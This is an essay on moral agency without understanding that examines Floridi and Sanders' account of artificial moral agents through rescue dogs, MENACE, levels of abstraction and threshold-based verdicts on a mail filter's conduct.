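# Moral agency without moral understanding

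## What does it mean to be moral without understanding morality?

In moral philosophy, a moral agent is an entity whose conduct can be morally good or bad. Adult humans are the standard case. Philosophers disagree about what else makes something a moral agent, but on most accounts it must be able to recognise moral considerations, act on them and answer for the result. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) proposed a much less demanding account, which they called "mind-less morality". They argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They were mainly interested in software, but they meant the account to cover animals and organisations too.

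One of Floridi's examples is the search-and-rescue dog, which is trained to track missing people and often saves lives. Owners and survivors praise and reward these dogs, though Floridi considers this gratitude irrelevant. For the dog, the search is a game. Floridi accepts that the dog is not morally responsible, meaning that it is not open, even in principle, to praise or blame for its actions. People who pat the dog after a successful search are thanking it or keeping up its training, not judging what it deserves. He still calls the dog a moral agent because it is the source of a morally good action.

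Many readers will hesitate at that last step because the rescue dog, as Floridi describes it, does good but lacks three things that usually accompany a good deed. Suppose a woman finds a wallet on a train and hands it in. She causes something good, since the owner gets the money back. She also acts for a moral reason, which is that the money belongs to someone else. She understands this reason well enough to explain it to a child and to see that it applies equally when a cashier gives her too much change. The reason also matters to her, and she would feel uneasy about keeping the wallet. In adult humans, causing good or evil, acting for moral reasons, understanding those reasons, and experiencing them as mattering occur together so often that we rarely need to ask which of them makes the conduct moral.

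### Four things that can come apart

Many things cause good or evil. Rain that ends a drought does good, but nobody calls it a moral agent. Floridi thinks a description on which a person and an earthquake look alike leaves out too much, so he adds conditions about how a system behaves at a chosen level of abstraction, meaning a chosen set of observable features. Unlike rain, a dog meets these conditions because it adapts its behaviour to what it encounters, and its motives are irrelevant to the distinction.

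Acting for moral reasons is more demanding. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) divides responsiveness to such reasons into three abilities and illustrates two of them with Aleks, who is choosing a way home. The quick path would injure a bystander and the slow one would hurt nobody. Aleks has to notice that the injury is morally relevant and treat it as counting against the quick path. He must also be able to base his decision on such considerations, so that he would be free to take the quick path if nobody were in the way. A search dog also changes course, but in response to scent, its handler and the prospect of play, none of which is a moral reason. That is an assumption about dogs, though, and a dog that digs faster because the person under the rubble is crying out in distress may be responding to a moral reason. Mark Rowlands holds that animals can be moved by moral reasons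 that they are unable to examine.

Moral understanding is a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, which an agent shows by explaining its moral judgements and by judging new cases. Semler distinguishes it from responsiveness to moral reasons by imagining someone who follows a moral rulebook. This person may recognise the relevant reasons, give each its proper weight and act accordingly, without knowing why the rulebook assigns those weights. She warns against setting the standard for understanding too high, since ordinary people act largely on intuition and even philosophers struggle to form fully coherent moral views.

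Experiencing morality as mattering is harder to define, because philosophers don't agree on what "moral experience" means. *What (if anything) is Moral Experience* (McGrath, 2025) collects several uses of the phrase. Maurice Mandelbaum, writing in 1955, meant the feeling of a demand that seems to come from outside oneself. Robert Audi's main example is the indignation of someone who watches a lazy student copy from a conscientious one. Uriah Kriegel looks for moral states of mind that there is "something it is like" to be in. All three proposals involve phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something, such as a pain that hurts. Philosophers contrast it with access consciousness, which requires only that information be available for uses such as memory and reasoning. A system might in principle have access consciousness while feeling nothing.

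Phenomenal consciousness does not amount to moral experience, however. Eric Wiland proposes that experiences of pleasure and suffering are themselves moral experiences. McGrath objects that the pain of breaking a toe need not be a moral experience. A rescue dog presumably enjoys the chase and dislikes the cold, but it may still have no sense that anyone's life is important. McGrath also distinguishes the experience that people list on a résumé, which comes from practice at an activity, from impressions that present the world as being a certain way. A veteran rescue dog has years of practice at saving people but, if Floridi is right about the game, no impression that saving them is good. Floridi and Sanders can therefore use the word "mind-less" in their slogan without denying that dogs have minds. They need to deny only that a dog's standing as a moral agent depends on its having one.

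### Agents and patients

A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong or benefit in a way that matters morally. Moral philosophers usually discuss rescue dogs as moral patients, animals that a handler might overwork or abandon. In the encyclopedia entry *Moral agents*, Haksar (1998) calls moral patients "moral recipients" and says that others owe them consideration for their own sakes. He defines moral agents as beings that are accountable for at least some of their conduct, have duties, and are therefore open to praise and blame. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

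On an older view, found in Kant, only persons, meaning rational beings, can act morally, and only persons can be owed anything. In Kant's words, "a human being has duties only to human beings". *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* (Korsgaard, 2012) connects this with his idea that to owe someone a duty is to be constrained by that person's will, as someone who has made a promise is bound until the other party releases her. Animals take no part in making moral laws, so they cannot bind anyone in the name of those laws. Kant still thought there were limits on how people may treat animals. *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (Broadie and Pybus, 1974) quotes his lectures, in which a dog that has served long and faithfully deserves a reward "on the analogy of human service". A man who shoots his dog once it is useless fails in no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but he damages his own humanity.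 By this reasoning, a retired rescue dog should have a comfortable old age even though its service only resembles moral service.

Much of the later criticism concerned moral patients. Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, ascribes equal inherent value to every "subject-of-a-life", a being with beliefs, desires and memories to whom it matters what happens to it, whether or not it is capable of moral agency. He cautiously draws the line at mentally normal mammals aged one year or more, which includes an adult rescue dog. Korsgaard argues for a similar result from Kant's premises. She distinguishes two senses in which persons are what Kant called "ends in themselves": in the active sense, their choices can place others under an obligation, and in the passive sense, others must treat their good as good absolutely. She argues that a person who pursues food, comfort or freedom from pain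 as worth having relies on her standing as a creature for whom things can go well or badly, and that other animals are such creatures too. Both philosophers thus widen the class of moral patients while restricting moral agency to beings that can reflect on principles.

Floridi observes that environmental ethics has enlarged the class of moral patients for decades while few people have reconsidered the class of agents, and he regards this as lopsided. He sets out how the two classes may relate. They may coincide, as in Kant, or all agents may be patients while some patients are not agents, as in most writing on animals. He only briefly considers an agent that is not a patient, which he thinks would have to be something like Aristotle's God, affecting the world but never affected by it. He seems to dismiss this possibility too quickly. Haksar allows a "weak sense" of moral agency in which robots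 and corporations might be agents without being recipients, and Semler points out that if only conscious beings can be patients, an unconscious machine could be a moral agent to which nobody owes anything. Floridi and Sanders avoid this difficulty only by also defining patients broadly enough to include software, which others can act upon for good or evil.

### Two meanings of "moral source"

Floridi enlarges the class of moral agents by appealing to the "moral game", the interactions in which agents cause moral good or evil. He writes that agents, including human beings, "should be evaluated as moral if they do play the 'moral game'". Whether they intend to play it, or know that they are playing, is "relevant only at a second stage", when the question is whether they are morally responsible. The rescue dog, for example, knows that it is playing a game but not that it is also playing the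 moral one. One reason he gives is that nobody has guaranteed access to another agent's mental states, so a test for moral agency should rest on what can be observed. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges conduct by its results, could still regard people as moral agents while ignoring their feelings, knowledge and intentions, because they would still be raising or lowering the general welfare.

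On this usage, the moral source of an act is the agent from which the good or evil comes. Semler uses almost the same words for something narrower. She defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", by which she roughly means an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. This excludes animals, young children, cash machines and simple chatbots. She describes the criteria of Floridi and Sanders as highly revisionary. Kenneth Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* supports her on this point, since it treats the link between moral agency and accountability for one's behaviour as a comparatively uncontroversial part of the concept. Floridi also says "accountable", but he means only that the agent is the source of the act. Semler's standard still differs from the traditional one, because she argues that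 a sufficiently capable robot without consciousness could in principle meet it, even though animals with feelings do not.

Much confusion comes from switching between these two meanings. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program keeps sending poorer patients to the back of the queue. Someone calls the program the source of an injustice, which may well be true in Floridi's sense if the program behaves flexibly enough to count as an agent. A listener infers that the program is a moral agent, adds that moral agents deserve blame for the wrongs they do, and concludes that the program is to blame and the hospital no longer is. The listener has changed the meaning of "agent" partway through the argument. Someone else might make the same mistake in reverse, arguing that because blaming a program makes no sense, the program is no moral agent, so nothing morally bad has come from it and the queue is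 merely a technical fault.

Brey (2014) proposes avoiding the ambiguity by calling the components of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", rather than ascribing moral agency to artefacts. The dog example alone gives little reason to prefer Floridi's vocabulary to Brey's. Semler could accept that the dog saved a life, that it adapted its behaviour to do so and that it bears no responsibility, and still decline to call it a moral agent. Floridi and Semler still disagree about whether the wider class should be called moral agents. Floridi thinks it should, because people make moral evaluations without assigning responsibility, as parents do with small children. Semler says that those who leave out the usual capacities must justify such an expansive definition.

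### Three questions in place of one

Asking whether something can be moral without understanding morality therefore covers at least three questions: whether people may evaluate its conduct in moral terms, whether they may credit it with moral reasons, and whether they may blame it when it does wrong. For Floridi's dog, the answers are yes, no and no, though the second depends on his claim that the search is only play. For a four-year-old who gives half her lunch to a crying friend, the answers are yes, probably yes and no. She probably acted for the friend's sake, but hardly anyone would seriously blame her if she had kept the lunch. For Semler's imagined robot, all three answers are yes, although she grants that praise meant to make it happy would be out of place.

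The answers partly depend on one another. Views like Semler's base responsibility on the capacity to identify, respond to and understand moral reasons. On these views, an agent that is open to blame must also be able to act for moral reasons, and its conduct can be evaluated. These implications don't hold in reverse. For example, judging that the dog did well doesn't settle why it acted as it did.

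The three questions also require different evidence. A record of past searches is enough to show whether a dog reliably finds people. It cannot show whether the dog searches for their sake, which is a question about canine psychology, because a dog that loved the game and a dog that cared about the victims might find the same number of people. Deciding whether an agent can be blamed also requires a judgement about what it must be capable of before others can fairly hold its conduct against it.

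## Can observable behaviour alone make something a moral agent?

Floridi and Sanders think observed behaviour can show that a rescue dog is a moral agent, not just how well it searches, as long as the observer has decided beforehand which features to look at. Their notion of an agent comes from computing rather than moral philosophy. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, sees a tension between the two disciplines because AI researchers often describe agents without assuming they have subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Floridi and Sanders start from this thinner notion and make it precise before they add anything moral to it.

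### Choosing what to observe

When Alan Turing discussed in 1950 whether machines can think, he specified a situation, a conversation through a computer interface, and asked what a machine would have to do there to count as intelligent, rather than define thinking. Floridi and Sanders treat agency the same way. They suspect that philosophers keep disagreeing about the necessary and sufficient conditions for being an agent because they have not said at what level of description the conditions apply. Their paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, therefore uses a "Method of Abstraction", which takes much of its terminology from formal methods, the area of computer science that uses discrete mathematics to specify how information systems behave.

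Floridi explains the method with an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector, says "it" has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, has noticed that the engine is not original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, knows the market value is stable but spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, though it could be a motorcycle or an aeroplane. Each tracks different observables. An observable is a variable with a declared kind of value and a statement of the feature it stands for, such as the number of previous owners. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, and analysing a system at that level produces a model of it. If Delia, a prospective buyer, tracks everything that Anne and Ben track, her level is lower, or more concrete, than either of theirs.

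Since agents act, the observer also needs a way to describe change. A system's state is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and a transition is a change from one state to another. Floridi and Sanders call a transition external if it takes input from the environment or yields output to it, and internal if it does neither. The same event can be external at one level and internal at another. To an observer who tracks a car's speed but not its accelerator pedal, the car seems to reach sixty miles an hour by itself. Leaving out observables can also make a transition look non-deterministic, with several possible next states, when the missing values would have shown which one would follow.

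### Three conditions for being an agent

Floridi and Sanders set three conditions for agency to exclude things such as earthquakes. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes part of their original wording. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change state without responding directly to an interaction, which requires at least two states and an internal transition. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience how to operate. A system is an agent at a given level of abstraction if it meets all three conditions at that level.

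"Autonomy" means much less here than in moral philosophy, where it usually refers to governing oneself by principles. One of Floridi's examples is a hospital thermostat. If an observer tracks the room temperature, data about the patients and the thermostat's control of the heater, the thermostat is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable, because it only turns inputs into outputs. If the observer sees only the colour of the device, which changes in response to something in the room that the observer is not tracking, Floridi says the thermostat is autonomous. It stops being autonomous once the observer tracks whatever causes the change.

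Floridi says something similar about SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to fracture the structure underneath. An observer who measures only the electrical properties sees no cause for the changes, so the paint counts as autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer also tracks the vibrations, Floridi classes the paint as an agent. Once the observer has a model of how the paint works, its changes follow directly from the vibrations, and it is no longer an agent. Floridi seems generous in calling the paint an agent at all, because he says that it adapts its state to the data, whereas his definition of adaptability requires a change in the rules.

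Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a richer test that profiles each system by its goal-directedness, its autonomy, and its ability to affect its surroundings directly, plan over the long term and act for reasons. SmartPaint would presumably score low on most of these, even if the observer knew little about its chemistry.

### A machine made of matchboxes

The fullest illustration of the three conditions is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. MENACE plays O and moves first. If rotations and reflections of the board count as the same position, there are about 300 positions in which O may have to move, and each has its own matchbox. The box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each free square. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at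 random and puts an O on the matching square. A game takes at most five draws.

MENACE learns between games. If it has lost, the operator removes the beads it played, one from each box used. After a draw, the operator returns each of those beads with one extra bead of the same colour, and after a win, with three extra. Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads each for the centre, a corner and an edge, the only distinct openings once symmetry is taken into account. The chance of opening in the centre is 4 in 12, or 33%. After a loss that began in the centre, it falls to 3 in 11, about 27%. After a win that began there, it rises to 7 in 15, about 47%. Over many games the losing moves disappear until, in Floridi's account, MENACE can no longer lose.

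Whether MENACE is an agent depends on what the observer can see:

- Someone who watches a single game sees MENACE respond to its opponent and make moves that no visible rule dictates. Floridi counts it as interactive and autonomous. One game cannot show whether its way of choosing moves is changing, so it is not adaptable.
- Someone who watches a long series of games without opening the boxes finds that MENACE favours different moves from before and loses less often. As far as this observer can tell, the rule by which it chooses moves has changed. MENACE is therefore adaptable, and so it is an agent.
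- Someone who can see the boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions finds a rule that never changes. The chance of any move is the number of beads of its colour divided by the number of beads in the box. Only the bead counts change, and they belong to the machine's state. MENACE is not adaptable at this level, so it is not an agent.

Floridi accepts this result and applies it to software. Interested users could once read a program's code, but most users today cannot. He therefore thinks a level that hides the code is appropriate for current programs, such as an email filter that learns its owner's preferences. But this makes agency oddly easy to lose. If the filter's developer published the code, the filter would stop being an agent for anyone who read it, even though it would still sort email exactly as before.

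People might lose their agency in the same way. If neuroscientists could track everything in a brain that determines what its owner does next, they would see fixed laws updating a very complicated state, and at that level no human being would be adaptable. Floridi mentions the dispute over whether science could ever model a person as such an automaton, and leaves it open. He could reasonably say that the right level for judging people is the one at which they ordinarily deal with each other, but he would need some reason for preferring this level besides the observer's ignorance. His account also contains a tension. When he defines adaptability, he remarks that it may follow from the other two conditions if a system visibly stores its rules as part of its state. MENACE's beads are clearly stored rules, yet he uses their visibility to show that MENACE is not adaptable.

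### Adding good and evil

None of the three conditions concerns morality. Floridi and Sanders add it with a definition they label (O). An action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such action. They describe (O) as neither consequentialist nor intentionalist, since it leaves open whether to evaluate an agent by the outcomes of its actions or by its intentions.

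Floridi and Sanders apply the definition to H and W, one human and the other artificial, whom an observer watches through a security camera in a hospital. Both record facts about a patient's health, make flexible decisions, such as when to change the room temperature, and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. Each has caused good or evil, so by (O) both are moral agents. They conclude that anyone who cannot tell from these observations which agent is human should accept that the class of moral agents includes artificial agents.

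But someone watching through a camera may also be unable to tell a good forged banknote from a genuine one. The forgery is still not money, because a note's genuineness depends on where it came from, which the camera does not record. A critic who thinks that moral agency requires intention or understanding can likewise say that H and W differ in something the observables leave out. The example can establish that the artificial one is a moral agent only if the observables already include everything that matters, and this is the point in dispute. The example works better as a challenge to the critic to say what is missing.

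Definition (O) has its own problems, because Floridi and Sanders take the notions of good, evil and action for granted. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Fabio Fossa observes that an agent can satisfy the definition regardless of who decides what is good or evil. Floridi and Sanders leave that decision to human beings, who agree on a limit that the agent must respect. This still doesn't explain what makes a good or an evil "moral". A patient who recovers is better off whether the cause is a doctor, a machine or luck, but nobody calls luck morally good. If any benefit to somebody is a moral good, (O) adds very little to the three conditions, because almost any agent can help or harm someone in some setting. SmartPaint that warns of a cracked bridge might save lives, so it would be a moral agent to anyone who didn't know how it works. If a moral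 good is instead a good that comes from a moral agent, the definition is circular.

The notion of action causes similar trouble. A dog's hair can set off a fatal asthma attack. The dog meets the three conditions, but shedding hair is not an action in the way that digging through rubble is. Philosophers usually use intention to separate actions from mere happenings, but Floridi and Sanders want to do without it. Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents, including Floridi, simply assume that such systems can act. Floridi and Sanders might reply that an agent's actions are the effects that depend on rules it can adapt. A dog digs differently after training, but it doesn't learn to shed. This reply seems promising, although it would need more work to deal with accidents, such as a trained dog dislodging a beam while it digs.

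### Goals and intentions

Floridi and Sanders expect critics to say that artificial agents lack goals, intentional states, freedom or responsibility. They think only the responsibility objection, which concerns praise and blame, has real strength.

Floridi and Sanders answer the objection from goals by adding goals to the list of observables. Machines can behave in goal-directed ways, so H and W could both pass the stricter test, and the observer still could not tell them apart. They still leave goals out of their official conditions, because they also want to analyse the joint effects of groups and organisations, which need not reflect anyone's goal.

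A critic may doubt that behaving as if one had a goal is the same as having one. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* compares Floridi and Sanders with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom it can be more useful to treat a system as a rational agent with goals than to explain its mechanism. By that standard, MENACE has the goal of not losing. Michie set this goal when he decided which beads the operator should take away, but that does not by itself disqualify it as MENACE's goal, since people also acquire many of their goals from parents, employers and evolution. A better objection is that nothing matters to MENACE, including whether it wins or loses. This objection concerns MENACE's lack of a mind rather than its goal-directed behaviour, which brings it close to the objection from intentions.

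According to that objection, a moral agent must mean or want to do what it does and be aware of doing it. Floridi and Sanders respond that nobody has guaranteed access to such states. *Do others mind?*, an article in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, develops this response more fully. It argues that any account that requires internal mental states for moral agency faces the problem of other minds, the puzzle of how anyone can know that other beings have minds. The article therefore recommends functional criteria. It also goes further than Floridi, concluding that a machine may one day be responsible for something that no human is responsible for, whether or not anyone could punish the machine.

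### Hard to detect or unnecessary?

The problem of other minds shows that mental states are hard to detect, but not that moral agency can exist without them. Suppose a witness gives false evidence. She has lied only if she believed that what she said was false. Jurors cannot inspect her beliefs and may never be certain about them, but it doesn't follow that people can lie without believing anything. The jurors have to infer her beliefs from evidence, such as what she saw that night and what she told her sister the next morning. Her behaviour is evidence of her beliefs but does not replace them, and behaviour could play the same role in judging whether something is a moral agent.

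If mental states were irrelevant because we cannot observe them directly, suffering would be as irrelevant as intention, since a dog's pain is no easier to inspect than its intentions. Cruelty to a dog would then require only that it yelps, even if it feels nothing. Most people would reject this and say that the yelp matters because it is a sign of pain.

Floridi doesn't apply the argument consistently either. He holds that an agent is morally responsible only if it has the right intentional states, but these are just as hard to observe when assigning responsibility. If people can judge intentions well enough to assign blame, they can judge them well enough to decide whether something is a moral agent. He therefore needs a different reason for leaving intentions out of the criteria for moral agency. His examples of parents evaluating small children's conduct suggest a better one, which is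 that moral evaluation has uses that don't depend on the agent's state of mind.

A more practical version of the argument from other minds is harder to dismiss. People treat strangers as moral agents within minutes of meeting them, so they must be relying on what they can observe. It therefore looks arbitrary to demand more from a machine that behaves the same way. But people also know that a stranger has a brain and body like their own and grew up among other people, so when she helps someone, it is reasonable to infer that she wanted to. A machine might produce the same behaviour by quite different means, in which case the behaviour is weaker evidence of a similar intention. How much weaker depends on what is known about the machine, so this doesn't rule out a machine with intentions.

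Functionalists about the mind hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in connecting a system's inputs, its other states and its behaviour. On this view, a machine with the right internal organisation would really intend to cure a patient. But this would not vindicate mindless morality, because the machine would meet the critic's standard by having a mind.

### Could it have done otherwise?

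Floridi and Sanders give two answers to the objection that artificial agents lack freedom. The first is that these agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. The second is that the agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptable. Floridi and Sanders hope to avoid the debate about whether determinism rules out free will.

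Non-determinism is a poor substitute for freedom. Several beads could come out of MENACE's box before each move, but if the wrong one comes out, that is due to chance. Someone whose arm jerked at random would not be freer for it. On Floridi's own account, a transition may also look non-deterministic only because the observer has left something out. A program that picks its moves using a long, fixed list of numbers might seem unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its programmer. It would be odd if the program's freedom depended on which of them was observing it.

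The point about choosing differently is stronger, because many philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism say something similar about people. But a critic who doubts that a machine can want or judge anything will also doubt that it can choose, so the word "chosen" is a problem. Floridi and Sanders could drop it and say only that the agent would have acted differently given different information. W, for example, would have changed the treatment if the patient's temperature had risen. Agency in their sense may require only this flexibility, which is much less than most people mean by free will.

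### Playing by rules and following them

Floridi writes that an agent can play the moral game "unintentionally and unwittingly". This comparison with games seems natural for chess, since people don't ask whether a computer knows what chess is before saying that it plays. But even a program that never makes an illegal move may only be conforming to the rules, meaning that its behaviour fits them. Following a rule also requires behaving that way at least partly because of the rule. A child who slides her bishop along the diagonals because she likes the pattern is conforming to the rules of chess. She follows them once she moves the bishop diagonally because that is how bishops move, and takes a move back when someone points out that it was illegal.

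MENACE conforms to the rules of noughts and crosses because its builder left out the beads for occupied squares. Floridi calls this "a built-in knowledge of legal plays", but the missing beads constrain MENACE as rails constrain a tram, and neither needs to know anything. He adds that MENACE could start without this advantage and learn which moves are legal. The operator would presumably remove a bead whenever it led to an illegal move. The rule would then help to explain why MENACE plays as it does, although the operator would be applying it. An ordinary chess program is a harder case. It may check each possible move against an encoded version of the rules, which then guides its play, so in that limited sense it follows the rules. Unlike the child, however, it doesn't treat an illegal move as a mistake that it has reason to avoid, because the check removes illegal moves before they reach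 the board.

Moral philosophers have long distinguished acting in accordance with duty from acting out of duty. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges every customer a fair price because it is good for business, does only the former. In the exchange that follows Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his work on AI, Floridi uses Kant's distinction to discuss degrees of compliance with the law. His account of moral agency doesn't require even the shopkeeper's outward compliance, since an agent that regularly does harm also counts as a moral agent.

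Floridi also distinguishes games with constitutive rules from games with constraining ones. The rules of chess are constitutive because chess moves don't exist until the rules define them. Football has constraining rules, which limit something people could already do, kick a ball. In the same symposium, the legal philosopher Massimo Durante illustrates the difference by noting that a cork can replace a lost knight, whereas footballers are embodied agents guided by intentions. A chess program can be a player for much the same reason that the cork can be a knight, since the other people involved only have to agree to treat its outputs as moves.

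Morality seems closer to football in this respect, because people could help and hurt each other before anyone made a rule about it. In football, affecting the match is not enough to make something a player. A dog that runs onto the pitch and knocks the ball past the goalkeeper has changed the match without joining either team. Floridi could reply that a rescue dog is not an intruder, since its handler trained it and sent it into the rubble. That is true, but then the dog is a player partly because of the handler's purposes, and observing the dog's behaviour would not be enough to show that it is a player.

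### The designer's view

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use the method of levels to argue against its inventors. They call the user's view LoA1 and the designer's view LoA2. Floridi instead uses LoA1 for the broad description on which a person and an earthquake look alike, and LoA2 for the description that adds the three conditions for agency. The designer's view is more like looking inside MENACE's boxes than watching H and W through a camera.

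Grodzinsky and colleagues imagine an artificial agent controlled by a table, which may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. If the table is unmodifiable, a designer can distinguish the agent from a human being, even if a user cannot. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They argue that the designer of an agent with a fully modifiable table also retains strong moral responsibility, even though that agent is capable of what they call "learning*" and "intentionality*" and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

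Floridi and Sanders can accept much of this. They agree that a system is not adaptable if the observer can see that its rules are fixed. Because they separate moral agency from responsibility, they can also accept that the designer of a fully modifiable agent is responsible for what it does. They disagree with Grodzinsky and colleagues about an agent whose table is fixed but hidden from its users. Floridi and Sanders would judge whether it is an agent from the users' view, while Grodzinsky and colleagues think the designer's knowledge shows that it is not a moral agent.

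Floridi denies that the choice of level is arbitrary. Observers can rank levels by how well they meet the specifications for a model, such as being informative, coherent, consistent with the data and able to explain them. For MENACE, however, the designer's level ranks higher, because someone who can see the beads can calculate the chance of every move and explain why MENACE improves, while someone who watches the games can only record that it does. If the highest-ranked level decides the question, MENACE is not an agent. Floridi could reply that the best level depends on the observer's purpose, and that someone deciding whether to rely on an email filter may learn more from its error rate than from its code. But then agency depends partly on what the observer wants to know. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, accept a similar conclusion. Drawing on anthropology and sociology,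 they describe agency as a status that emerges from social interactions and can change with the observer and the context. They also warn that this status can serve particular interests, since companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their AI models are agents.

### Agency without intelligence

In 2004, Floridi and Sanders set aside the question of whether machines have minds. Floridi has since answered it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argues that these models process text with extraordinary success, often indistinguishably from people, but have no intelligence or understanding. He concludes that agency can exist without intelligence. Some of his evidence consisted of mistakes, such as one model's failure to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Floridi reported this answer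 in the past tense because the models were improving and such errors did not last. For his conclusion to hold for models that answer such questions correctly, it has to rest on how they produce those answers.

Floridi's explanation is that people have adapted the world to suit the machines. A dishwasher cleans plates without working as a person does at a sink, because its makers have enclosed the task in an environment that suits the machinery. He calls this "enveloping" and, as Syndicate reports, prefers the name "artificial agency" to "artificial intelligence". He returned to the theme in a conversation that Public Seminar (2025) introduces by distinguishing solving a puzzle from understanding it. Moritz College of Law's lecture notice, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes his practical proposal to stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these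 systems are.

This later view is hard to combine with the earlier argument. If nobody has reliable access to mental states, that should count against denying understanding to a machine as much as against ascribing it. Floridi considers a language model's text often indistinguishable from human writing, so the text cannot settle the matter. He has to rely on what is known about how such models work, which means moving from the user's view towards the designer's. But by the reasoning he applied to MENACE, a model may not be an agent from the designer's view. Many language models keep the same parameters after training, and they seem to learn during a conversation only because earlier messages become part of their input. An observer who could see all this would find a fixed rule, as with MENACE's beads. Floridi thus calls the model an agent from what its users see and unintelligent from what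 its designers know, although he holds that analyses are fairly comparable only if they share a level of abstraction.

He could remove the difficulty by giving up his verdict on the opened matchboxes and counting a system as adaptable whenever experience changes its behaviour, even if the observer can see how. MENACE would then remain an agent with its boxes open, and people would remain agents however much neuroscientists discovered. But agency would depend on how a system is organised, so an observer who saw only its behaviour could be wrong about whether it was an agent.

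## Who decides what counts as good or bad conduct for such an agent?

In the hospital example, one agent kills a patient and the other cures her. Floridi and Sanders count both as moral agents, but they need a standard of conduct to say which is good. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* treats morality as a threshold. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it.

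### A score and a limit

The observer starts with the values of the observables, o₁ to oₙ, at the chosen level of abstraction. A threshold function f turns them into a single value, which for software is usually a number. The tolerance t is a limit that people have agreed on in advance. The agent is morally good at that level if, at all times,

f(o₁, …, oₙ) ≤ t.

Floridi thinks thresholds for human beings are only partly quantifiable and usually depend on some form of consensus, but he expects a formula for software thresholds. Either way, applying the definition requires four choices.

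| Choice | What it settles | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Observables | Which facts about the agent and its surroundings count | The observer, within the limits of what the designer lets others see |
| Threshold function | How those facts combine into one score | Whoever writes the formula; Floridi names nobody |
| Tolerance | How high the score may go | Human beings exercising ethical judgement, according to Floridi |
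| Period | How much of the agent's conduct the score covers | Floridi names nobody, and says only that the score must stay within the tolerance "at any time" |

Floridi mentions ethical judgement only in connection with the tolerance, but the other three choices can matter just as much.

### One mail filter, several verdicts

Suppose a mail filter handles 1,000 messages in a month, blocking 6 that its owner wanted and letting through 24 that she didn't. If f is the percentage of messages the filter sorts wrongly, f is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The filter is morally good if the owner tolerates an error rate of up to 5%, and morally bad if she tolerates only 2%.

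Suppose she minds losing a wanted message ten times as much as seeing an unwanted one. The score is now 10 × 6 + 24 = 84 per 1,000, or 8.4%, so the filter is bad even at a tolerance of 5%, although it has sorted the messages exactly as before. At that tolerance, any weight above about 4.3 for a lost message would make it bad. A different function can also change which of two filters is better. A rival filter that never blocks a wanted message but lets through 45 unwanted ones scores 4.5% under both weightings. It is worse than the first filter if all errors count equally, but much better if lost messages count tenfold.

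The period matters because errors can cluster. Suppose the filter makes 24 of its 30 errors in the first 250 messages and two in each of the next three batches of 250. Its score is 3% over the month but 9.6% in the first batch. Someone who checks every batch against a tolerance of 5% will call the filter bad, unless she excuses the first batch as a learning period. Recalculating the percentage after every message would be even stricter. If the filter sorted its first message wrongly, its score would then be 100%, and no later improvement could make it good "at any time".

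The choice of observables can hide a pattern. Suppose the six blocked messages were the only ones in Welsh. An observer who doesn't record the language of each message will see six ordinary mistakes and miss that the filter blocks all Welsh mail. A developer who looks only at average error rates may also miss a pattern. Suppose 100 customers receive the same amount of mail. If 90 of them have an error rate of 1% and the other ten have a rate of 21%, the average is 3%. Grodzinsky and colleagues contrast the designer's view with the user's to decide whether something is a moral agent, but the two views can also lead to different verdicts on its conduct.

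Floridi writes that there are "natural" levels of abstraction at which learning software counts as an agent. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, denies that any level is natural, and calls the level at which Floridi and Sanders identify moral agents "too artificial and too simple". If Lucas is right, nobody can defend a set of observables merely by calling it the natural way to view the system. Floridi's criteria for ranking levels, such as informativeness, do not settle which observables matter morally either. Recording the typeface of each message would give an observer more information, but that information would rarely be morally relevant.

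### From any error to a percentage

Floridi and Sanders had earlier used a stricter standard. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), they proposed adding artificial evil, which comes from things people have made, to the traditional categories of moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes. In one of their examples, a computer monitor restarts during an operation because its software is incompatible with other programs, putting the patient at greater risk. They define an evil action as one that can damage a patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily, where the "patient" may be a person or a piece of data.

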